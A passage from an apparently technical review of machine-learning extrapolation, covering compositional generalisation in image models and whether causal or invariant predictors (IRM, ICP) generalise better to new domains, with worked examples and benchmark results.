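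Their most striking example is the function sin(x² + y²), whose ripples get closer together further from the origin. The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points were 2.2 to 4 units away. An automated search through possible formulas found sin(x² + y²) from the training data. Let u be x² + y². The function repeats each time u increases by 2π. Training covers values of u from 1 to 4.84, and the test covers 4.84 to 16. Test values between 7.28 and 11.12 fall within the training range after subtracting 2π, and those between 13.57 and 16 do after subtracting 4π. These two intervals cover 56.2% of the test range of u and contained 56.3% of the test points.

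For those points, the training data and the fact that the function repeats are enough to determine the answer. The formula gave it with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same points, even though the true function stays between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of that error. These points were also further from the training data on average than the other test points (1.16 units against 0.82), so a system that declined to answer far from the data would have tended to decline where the answer could be determined.

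This is good evidence against using distance in raw coordinates as a guide, but it doesn't solve underdetermination. The training data cover only 61% of one cycle, so they never show the function repeating. The repetition came from the search, whose list of allowed operations included the sine. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula. Its far larger error on the training data gave some warning, but only because the data were almost perfect. With noisy measurements, a polynomial in u could fit about as well as the sine, and Proposition 1 would apply again. The 56.3% figure is also specific to the assumption that the function repeats, whereas anyone who accepts the whole formula can calculate the answer at every test point.

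Networks with sine activations, the right kind of unit for this function, also failed to extrapolate. They fitted the training points with 10 to 100 times less error than a ReLU network, but their error on the distant points was still between 1.10 and 1.31. Always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1.

The thesis is partly true by definition. If structural equivalence means preserving the relations of the process for every allowed input, then a structurally equivalent model has to be right everywhere, and calling a successful model "equivalent" after the fact explains nothing. The thesis becomes informative when someone can judge equivalence before the test, as with |x| and 1/r². Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a fitted network that exactly matches a process not made of straight pieces, even on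 test inputs chosen to make it fail. That result could hardly occur, because a fitted approximation almost always has some error. A more practical one is steady improvement outside the training data, as networks or training sets grow, on processes that the network cannot represent exactly.

The results of Aguilar and colleagues suggest that the thesis is too strict if "generalises" has its usual meaning of predicting well. Their feedforward network with inputs (sin x, cos x) was a fitted approximation, with an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the training window. Its error would be just as small at x = 1,000, because every x maps to a point on the same circle. The networks that received only r generalised to new angles in the same way. In both cases, only the step that matched new inputs with old ones was exact, and an approximation was good enough for the rest.

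## Unseen combinations of familiar factors

An input can be new even when every part of it is familiar. A blue circle, for example, is new to a network trained only on red squares, red circles and blue squares. Researchers call success on such inputs compositional generalisation. To test it, they choose a few factors, such as shape and colour or shape and position, and include every value of each factor in the training data but withhold some combinations. A withheld combination is outside the support of the training data but inside the box around it.

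### When effects add up

Take a field trial in which a plot either gets nitrogen (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0), and either gets phosphate (b = 1) or doesn't (b = 0). The yield is 4 tonnes with neither, 6 with nitrogen alone and 5 with phosphate alone. No plot gets both. If the yield is additive, meaning that f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), these three results are enough to work out the fourth:

f(1, 1) = g(1) + h(1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 6 + 5 − 4 = 7

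The point (1, 1) lies outside the convex hull of the other three because writing it as a weighted sum of them, with weights that add up to 1, requires a negative weight (the weights are 1, 1 and −1). A hull test would therefore classify (1, 1) as extrapolation, where predictions are expected to be unreliable, even though additivity determines the value there exactly.

This no longer works if the two factors interact. If f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c·a·b, the last term is zero on all three training plots, so every value of c fits them equally well. The yield with both fertilisers is 7 + c tonnes. If the two together scorch the crop and c is −5, the yield is 2 tonnes. As with the sine and the polynomial, predicting the yield requires an assumption beyond the training data.

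When additivity does hold, it greatly reduces the data needed. A table of 4 shapes and 8 colours has 32 cells, but an additive function on it has only 4 + 8 − 1 = 11 free parameters, so 11 well-chosen cells determine the other 21. The chosen cells have to connect all the shapes and colours through shared rows and columns. If squares and circles appear only in red and blue, and stars and hearts only in green and yellow, the data cannot determine the value for a green square.

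### Two theorems about pictures

A picture can also be additive, pixel by pixel. For example, a picture of two non-overlapping balls on a black background is the sum of a separate picture of each ball. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies autoencoders with this structure built in, trained on unlabeled pictures. The encoder turns each picture into several blocks of numbers, such as one block per ball, and the decoder makes an image from each block and adds the images together.

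Their theorem assumes that the true process is additive, like the decoder, and that both are smooth and one-to-one, as a whole and block by block. The true process must also be curved enough, because if it were purely linear, the network could mix up the factors without changing any picture. The training combinations must form a connected region with no infinitely thin parts, and the network must reproduce every training picture exactly. Under these conditions, each block the network learns encodes one of the true blocks, perhaps in a different order or on a different scale. The decoder is also correct for every combination of block values that each appeared in training, even if they never appeared together. This is called Cartesian-product extrapolation. When each block is a single number, these combinations fill the box around the training data.

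In the experiment, two balls moved up and down between heights 0 and 1, and no training picture had both balls above 0.5. Half of the missing height combinations lie inside the convex hull of the training combinations and half lie outside, but the theorem does not depend on this distinction. The additive decoder and an ordinary decoder both reproduced the training pictures with very small errors, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls high up. On the missing pictures, the rank correlation between the true heights and the network's latent values averaged 0.895 for the additive network and 0.737 for the ordinary one. An additive decoder cannot handle pictures in which one ball hides part of the other.

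Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for hidden parts by using a more general rule:

f(z₁, …, z_K) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each φₖ draws one object from its factors zₖ, and C combines the drawings. The network is given C and learns the φₖ from pictures labelled with the true factors. The theorem requires the functions to be smooth and every value of each object's factors in the test to occur in training. The training combinations must also show each object in full, so every pixel of an object in the background must be visible at least once. Finally, the learned and true φₖ must agree at one starting point. Under these conditions, a network that fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on the new combinations.

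The proof is easiest to follow when C is a plain sum. The rate at which the picture changes with z₁ then doesn't depend on z₂, so any z₂ from the training data can be used to measure it. Adding up these changes from the starting point recovers φ₁.

The researchers tested this on pictures of two small shapes. In training, one shape varied while the other kept a standard appearance. They compared two networks, both of which received the true factors. The ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on combinations like those in training and −0.50 over all combinations, while the network with C built in had 0.96 and 0.95. When the researchers left some positions out of training, the second network failed at exactly those positions. When the two shapes were always so similar that one permanently hid parts of the other, its R² over all combinations fell to 0.59. With another version of C, which broke the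 theorem's conditions, R² was still 0.98, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Separate numbers for separate factors

Researchers often don't know the rule that combines the factors in their data. Two sets of experiments from 2021 suggest that a disentangled representation, in which each number encodes one factor, is not enough to predict unseen combinations without that rule. Many researchers had hoped it would be.

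In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders, which add random noise to the compressed code, to reproduce pictures from two collections. In dSprites, a white shape varies in form, size, angle and position. In 3D Shapes, an object in a room varies in form, size and angle, and the colours of the object, wall and floor also vary. For an easy test on dSprites, the researchers divided each factor into three ranges and withheld one of the 243 combinations from training. For a harder test, they withheld every picture with a square in the right half.

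All the networks passed the easy test and failed the harder one, however disentangled they were. Disentanglement changed only the type of mistake. The more disentangled networks replaced the square with a similar shape that had appeared in that place during training, and the others tended to draw a blob. A decoder trained directly on the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled, also failed the harder test.

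A likely reason is that some factors interact. In a room, the colours of the floor and the wall affect different pixels, so their effects add up. The effects of shape and position do not, because the pixels that a square lights up depend on where it is. For "square on the left" plus "circle on the right" minus "circle on the left", the additive formula gives a circle on the right and some debris on the left, instead of a square on the right.

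Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested the reverse task, predicting a picture's factors from the picture. They trained more than 2,000 networks using 17 methods. On withheld combinations in 3D Shapes, 15 methods had an R² above 0.97. Scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.68 on dSprites and from −0.17 to 0.49 on MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robotic finger. Most methods scored above 0.9 on MPI3D when the data was split at random.

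Schott and colleagues suggest that 3D Shapes was easier because the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same place in every picture. The two tests also withheld different kinds of combinations. A 3D Shapes picture was in the training set if at least one of four factors had its first value, so the networks still saw every combination of any three of these factors. For MPI3D, the rule depended only on the horizontal and vertical positions, and the networks never saw 72% of the pairs of positions.

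Among disentanglement methods, the more disentangled networks tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.63), but as a group these methods did worse than ordinary supervised training. A small network that received the true factors scored above 0.99 on every split, but it only had to copy its input. Perfectly separated factors are enough for reading off the factors, but Montero and colleagues showed with their decoder that they are not enough for drawing the picture.

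### How many combinations a network needs

*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero's group, suggested that earlier reports of success may have come from tests that withheld very few combinations. In more recent experiments, researchers have varied the number of combinations withheld.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to identify two factors with n values each, where each value appeared in k combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy at identifying digits in new colours fell by about 78%. In a similar test with k = 1, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% with up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Adding new combinations helped more. Accuracy on withheld combinations was at chance when the networks were trained on less than 10% of all combinations, mostly between 60%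 and 80% when they were trained on 25% to 75%, and above 90% on most datasets beyond that. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the withheld combinations to choose the best stage of training.

Networks that generate pictures show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to draw simple objects with requested properties. These models turn random noise into a picture step by step. The table shows how accurately they drew one property on withheld pairs, depending on the share of pairs included in training.

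| Pair of factors | Property scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and number of objects | number | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and size | size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and shape | shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number of objects | shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

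On familiar pairs, accuracy was above 99% throughout. The result in the last row is partly a measurement problem, because most of the objects touched and the scoring program treated them as one. In another experiment, every network trained on about 15,000 pictures, but the average number of colours per shape varied. Accuracy on withheld pairs was about 40% with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

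The perfect score for shape and position and the earlier failure with squares on the right came from different kinds of test. Sethi and colleagues sampled their training pairs from the whole grid, so a square missing from one position had probably appeared at neighbouring ones. Montero and colleagues had removed squares from half the picture area at once. An ability to fill in only between neighbouring positions could explain both results.

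Benchmarks that withhold few combinations may therefore overstate how well models generalize to unseen ones. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), for example, trains on 75% of the combinations (120 of 160) in a dataset of coloured digits on coloured backgrounds.

The type of generator also matters. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained two kinds on faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model could draw a blond man who was not smiling, a combination missing from its training data. MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing pieces from a fixed list, produced a badly distorted face. The researchers then changed one difference between the two designs at a time, using pictures of simple shapes, and found that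 most of the improvement came from having the network predict continuous quantities instead of choosing from a list. When they hid each factor's label 10% of the time during training, the diffusion model typically failed on some new combinations, even though it received all the labels in the test.

Large pretrained networks handle new combinations better than networks trained from scratch, but they still make errors. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They used two combinations per value to locate each concept in the networks' representations, and could then identify at least one factor in new combinations with over 90% accuracy on every dataset. No network identified everything correctly. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. Captions in LAION-400M, a dataset of the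 kind used to train such models, rarely or never mention a "melted apple" or a "tiny seat".

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) also found differences between designs. The vision-language model ViLT did best at matching colours to objects in two-object scenes, and a classifier built from a diffusion model beat CLIP on unfamiliar pairings. All these models are several years older than the current leading ones, which may behave differently.

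### Separate directions or independent mechanisms

Uselis and colleagues found that, among the classifiers they trained from scratch, those that handled new combinations well represented a red square as roughly the sum of a "red" vector and a "square" vector. This additive structure became strong (R² above 0.8) only when the networks had seen more than 75% of the combinations. The researchers prove that if the structure is exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that is right on all the others. Networks need many more in practice because they have to learn the representation first.

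This supports the representational account, but only if "representation" means separate directions for separate factors. Being close to the training data, or surrounded by it, does not explain the result. If the colour and shape vectors all point in independent directions, each combination is represented by a corner of the convex hull of all the combinations, so a withheld combination lies outside the hull of the others even in an ideal representation.

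The causal account requires each factor's effect on the picture to stay the same, but the factors can be correlated. In the experiment with two balls, the balls were never both high, so one ball's height carried information about the other's, yet the additive decoder still worked.

The experiment by Wiedemer and colleagues comes closest to separating the geometric and causal explanations. Both networks received the true factors, perfectly separated, but only one had the correct rule for combining objects built in. The difference in their results therefore points to the mechanism. However, because the researchers supplied the rule, the experiment doesn't show that training could have found it.

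Sethi and colleagues have evidence that training may not keep a network's mechanisms separate. They took a network that had learned four factors and asked it to produce familiar shapes at positions outside the training range. Shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Asking for an unfamiliar size did not affect shape, position or colour.

When the factors act independently, both accounts predict success on withheld pairs, so accuracy on those pairs doesn't distinguish between them. A better experiment would keep the factors and the withheld pairs the same but change the process that draws the pictures. In one version, colour would affect only colour, while in the other, red objects would also be stretched, and the training pairs would include enough red objects to reveal this. If separate directions are sufficient, networks with equally disentangled representations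 should do equally well in both versions, but if the mechanism matters, as the causal account predicts, they should fail in the second unless they have learned how colour changes shape. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Montero and colleagues that highly disentangled networks can still fail on new combinations when factors interact, which fits the causal prediction.

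A complementary experiment keeps the data fixed and changes how the network computes. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) studied whether diffusion models could draw more objects than any training picture contained. Only some could. In those models, the correction that the network made to each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few of the requested properties. When Bradley forced a failing model to work in this local way, it succeeded, which is evidence that local computation helped cause the success. Locality probably helps because in these scenes an object on one side of the picture has little effect on the pixels on the other.

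## Causal features and prediction in new places

A network trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels in deserts may sort the animals by their backgrounds, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. This definition refers to stability and does not mention causes. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that other researchers also typically use the term for correlations that fail at test time.

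The causal account gives a reason to expect some correlations to hold in new places. If the records include all the direct causes of an outcome, and those causes produce it in the same way in a new place, a predictor that uses only those causes will keep working there. A predictor that uses other features may fail.

Inputs from a new place, such as another hospital or region, may still be inside the support of the training data. *OoD Bench* (Ye, 2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test data come from visibly different domains, from correlation shift, where familiar features occur together at different rates. Correlation shift can happen entirely inside the support, and most of the debate about causal features concerns this kind of shift.

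### When a causal predictor wins

A small example, adapted from one by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows what a causal predictor gains and gives up:

Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = Y + N₂

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be the nitrogen dose on a plot, Y the yield and X₂ the number of trailer loads, each measured relative to its average in suitable units. N₁ and N₂ are independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1.

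The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself. It misses Y by N₁, so its mean squared error is 1. Adding X₂ helps because X₂ contains information about N₁. The best prediction from both features is (X₁ + X₂)/2, which misses Y by (N₁ − N₂)/2. Its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so adding the non-causal feature X₂ halves the error.

In a new place where N₂ has variance v, the error of X₁ alone is still 1, while the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (1 + v)/4. The causal predictor, X₁, is therefore better only if v is more than 3. At v = 2, the other predictor's error has risen by half, to 0.75, but is still lower than the causal predictor's. At v = 9, it is 2.5. The error is larger still, 3.5, if the relationship between Y and X₂ reverses, so that X₂ = −Y + N₂, and X₁ and N₂ both have variance 1.

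A change in X₂ can cause arbitrarily large errors in a predictor that uses it, so predicting from X₁ alone gives the smallest worst-case error. This is the theoretical argument for causal predictors, but it doesn't show which predictor does better when the changes are mild.

Distance from the training data does not matter in this example. Neither predictor's error contains X₁, so a much larger dose would leave both errors unchanged as long as the equations still held. Bell curves also have no upper or lower limit, so every pair of values is already inside the support.

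### Searching for relations that hold everywhere

Usually nobody knows in advance which features are causes. If predictions from the causes are stable, though, stability can help to identify them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use this idea in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), takes data from several settings and tests, for each subset of the features, whether the best predictor and its leftover errors are the same in every setting. It then reports the features common to all the subsets that pass.

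Suppose X₁ and N₂ each have variance 1 in one place and 4 in another, while N₁ has variance 1 in both. The table gives the best rule for each subset, with its mean squared error in brackets.

| Features | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (2) | 0 (5) |
| X₁ | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.56X₂ (2.22) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ (0.8) |

Only X₁ passes, so ICP would correctly identify it as the cause, given enough data. But this result depends on how the two places differ. If X₁ had the same variance in both, Y would have the same distribution in both, so the empty subset would also pass and ICP would identify no causes.

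Testing every subset soon becomes impractical, since 23 features already have about 8 million subsets. It also makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation instead of selecting features. The aim is a representation for which the same final layer is the best one in every training environment, their term for a setting in which someone collected data. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

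Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

where Φ is the network's prediction, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the final step is not the best one there, and the penalty is positive. For the two places in the table, predicting X₁ gives a penalty of zero. Predicting (X₁ + X₂)/2 gives zero in the first place but 2.25 in the second, where slightly smaller predictions would be more accurate.

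### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits, a task that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes in detail. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so someone who read every digit correctly would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, using the wrong colour for 20% of the digits in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

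A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets and 10% of the time in the test. When shape and colour disagree in the combined training data, colour is right more often, so the most accurate rule there ignores shape. The test pictures are within the support of the training data, because every combination of digit, label and colour also occurs in training. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test, while IRM scored about 67%, which is close to the 75% limit.

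Later comparisons were less favourable to IRM. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ordinary training scored 21.1% on the reversed colours and IRM scored 21.5%. Twelve other established methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's new method reached 59.9%. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another version of the task, with two colours for each label, mixed 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training there, although a network given the digits in grey worked perfectly.

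Part of the difficulty is choosing settings such as λ. Researchers often pick the settings that give the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. This procedure favours classifiers that use colour, because they reach about 85% accuracy on such data, while those that use shape reach at most 75%.

In this task colour is the better guide during training, but networks can also pick up spurious features that they don't need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trace this to geometric and statistical imbalances in the data. To illustrate the statistical kind, suppose the label y is 1 or −1, one feature always equals y, and another equals y in 90% of the examples and −y in the rest. A linear classifier could classify every example correctly using only the first feature. But if gradient descent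 starts with both weights at zero, its first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times its feature, which is 1 for the first feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the second. After that step, the unreliable feature has 80% as much weight as the reliable one.

### Invariance in the training environments only

IRM can also fail for a more basic reason: a relation may be the same in every training environment and still change elsewhere. For example, in the earlier equations for X₁, Y and X₂, the variances of X₁ and N₂ could be 1 and 0.5 in the first training place, and 3 and 1 in the second. The best prediction from X₂ alone is then 0.8X₂ in both places, with errors of 0.4 and 0.8. This rule meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the causal rule, whose error is 1 in both places, so IRM selects it. In a third place, where X₁ has variance 1 and N₂ has variance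 4, the error of the 0.8X₂ rule is 2.64. ICP would reject this rule because the variance of its errors differs between the two training places.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski published general proofs of such failures in 2021. In one linear model, IRM's best solution relies on non-causal features whenever there are at least as many of them as training environments. For nonlinear networks, they proved that a predictor can nearly meet the condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data that differ enough from the training data. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found this pattern on coloured digits, where most methods failed because their representations were invariant only across the training environments.

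*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Which bit is stable makes no difference in this abstract version. With real networks, however, IRMv1's failures were clearer when colour was stable and shape was not, so how easily a network picks up a feature matters as well as how stable the feature is.

More varied training environments can help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a third training environment to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, accuracy on the reversed test was still far below accuracy elsewhere. When colour mostly disagreed with the label, the gap was much smaller. This result fits both the geometric and causal accounts, since the extra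 data make the test more familiar and show that the link between colour and label is unstable.

Researchers can also supply the causal knowledge themselves. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) starts from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may change, such as the one that sets the colour, and looks for the predictor with the best worst-case performance. The guarantee depends on how accurate the diagram is.

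### Ordinary training on standard benchmarks

Domain generalisation is the study of prediction in new places, and a "domain" is one such place or data source. By 2020 researchers had developed many specialised algorithms, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, no other method clearly beat it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent testing.

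Ordinary training matched the best methods but still did not do well overall. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports that its accuracy averaged 66.6% across the seven datasets, ranging from 40.9% on the hardest to 98.0% on rotated digits.

*WILDS* (2020) moved the tests to real data, including satellite pictures and tissue samples. It includes only datasets where the shift substantially reduced accuracy. However, a drop in accuracy does not mean a model should have ignored a feature. If v rises from 1 to 2.5 in the worked example, the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises from 0.5 to 0.875, but dropping X₂ would increase the error further.

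The possible gain also depends on the amount of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a milder version of the coloured digits, using a network trained on grey digits as the ideal.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | IRM | Grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Ordinary training was 13 points behind the ideal with 500 examples but only 3 points behind with 2,000. IRM's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 3 points to 1. According to the paper, specialised methods should help most when the spurious signal is simple and changes sharply, as colour does here, and less when the changes are subtle and spread over many features.

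### Known causes against all available features

Poor results for IRM could simply mean that IRM is bad at finding causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the causes by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. In one task, a model learns from workers in some regions of the United States to predict whether a worker earns at least $56,000, and is then tested on workers in another region.

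Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider group of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome and those where the feature and the outcome affect each other. For income, the causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth, and the wider group added others such as education, occupation and hours worked.

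| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome.

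Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more between familiar and new domains with causal features than with all features. The drop was smaller only for deaths in hospital, where the causal models predicted the majority outcome. Five of the tasks had features that were clearly effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. Adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five.

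The methods that look for invariance did no better. Eight tasks had enough data for IRM and four related methods, and none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP could run on six tasks. It rejected every subset of features in four and found no causes in the fifth. In the sixth, which was about unemployment, it chose a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the last week, although the second is a result of unemployment. In a preliminary trial on the same task, a different algorithm identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

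The worked example shows how these results and the theory can both be right. If v stays below 3 in every new domain, (X₁ + X₂)/2 predicts better in all of them, although X₁ alone still has the better worst case over all possible values of v. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations, where using all features was best unless the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome.

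The example can also explain the larger drops in accuracy. Suppose the new domain has an unmeasured cause that raises Y by 1. The causal predictor does not include this cause, so its error doubles from 1 to 2. X₂ rises along with Y, so the predictor that uses both features captures half of the increase, and its error rises only from 0.5 to 0.75. The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes, which is rarely true of survey or hospital records.

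Mechanisms can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may have improved teaching results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They dispute how often the theory's assumptions hold, not the theory itself.

They explain the success of ordinary training by arguing that if every domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, for example if one region has more older workers but people with the same features have the same chance of a high income in every region. It fails if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, the coloured-digit environments contain the same combinations of picture and label at different rates, and the best classifier for one is among the worst for another.

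The comparison is also a limited test of the causal account. The causal lists are short, and five causal features can hardly predict as well as 7,491 features of all kinds. Nastl and Hardt checked that their conclusions did not depend on misclassifying a single feature. In most tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets, and almost none beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the skill the question tested improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, but the mix of skills varied a lot between schools.

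### The dispute over unstable features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. This relation changed a lot for place of birth and race in the income task, but hardly at all for many non-causal features in the tasks they examined. They inferred that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the outcome.

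The relation between a single cause and the outcome can also change because other causes have changed, even if the full mechanism has not. This would explain why using all the features worked, but it makes the causal account harder to use, because anyone who has to measure a feature's stability before trusting it could select features for stability directly, without asking whether they are causes.

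Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the effect of the non-causal features changed sign between training and test. The causal predictor did better than the alternative when the sign changed and worse when it did not. But the simulated outcome is calculated from those "non-causal" features, so they could equally be real causes whose effects reverse. The simulation confirms that unstable features harm prediction, which both sides accept.

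Another reply is that the benchmarks may be poor tests of reliance on spurious features. Across many models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If spurious features seriously harmed predictions, models that exploited them should score better on familiar data and worse on new data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined and concluded that these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations. In related work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation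 Learning*, Salaudeen gives the condition that non-causal correlations must reverse or become much noisier. In the worked example, "much noisier" means v above 3.

Harmful shifts occur in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to spot collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis, like X₂ in the example. The model is therefore most likely to miss undiagnosed patients, who have no tube yet and most need the model's help.

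Averages can hide such failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples where models that did better on familiar data performed worse, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with conditions of the membrane around the lungs. The negative correlation alone proves little, because a search for examples that good models get wrong will almost always find some. The evidence is more convincing because the examples had a medical condition in common and the researchers separated out cases that were simply hard.

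*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found that higher accuracy on new data sometimes came with lower accuracy on familiar data. The pattern appeared in a set of tissue images and, to varying degrees, in four of the five other datasets that the researchers had chosen without knowing whether it would appear.

These replies weaken the conclusion that causal features have no value, but they don't show that causal predictors usually predict better. A benchmark built only from harmful shifts would favour causal methods, just as one with only mild shifts favours ordinary training. Choosing between the two predictors in the worked example requires knowing how often v exceeds 3 in the places where the chosen predictor will be used.

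### What an agent must know to handle every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the data-generating process. Before this, it was not known whether some other inductive bias would be enough.

The environment is a causal graph whose variables each have a finite number of values. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the variables. A shift is a local intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value or changes its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. Random mixtures of these interventions also count as shifts. The agent is told which shift has happened but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible expected reward minus its own expected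 reward.

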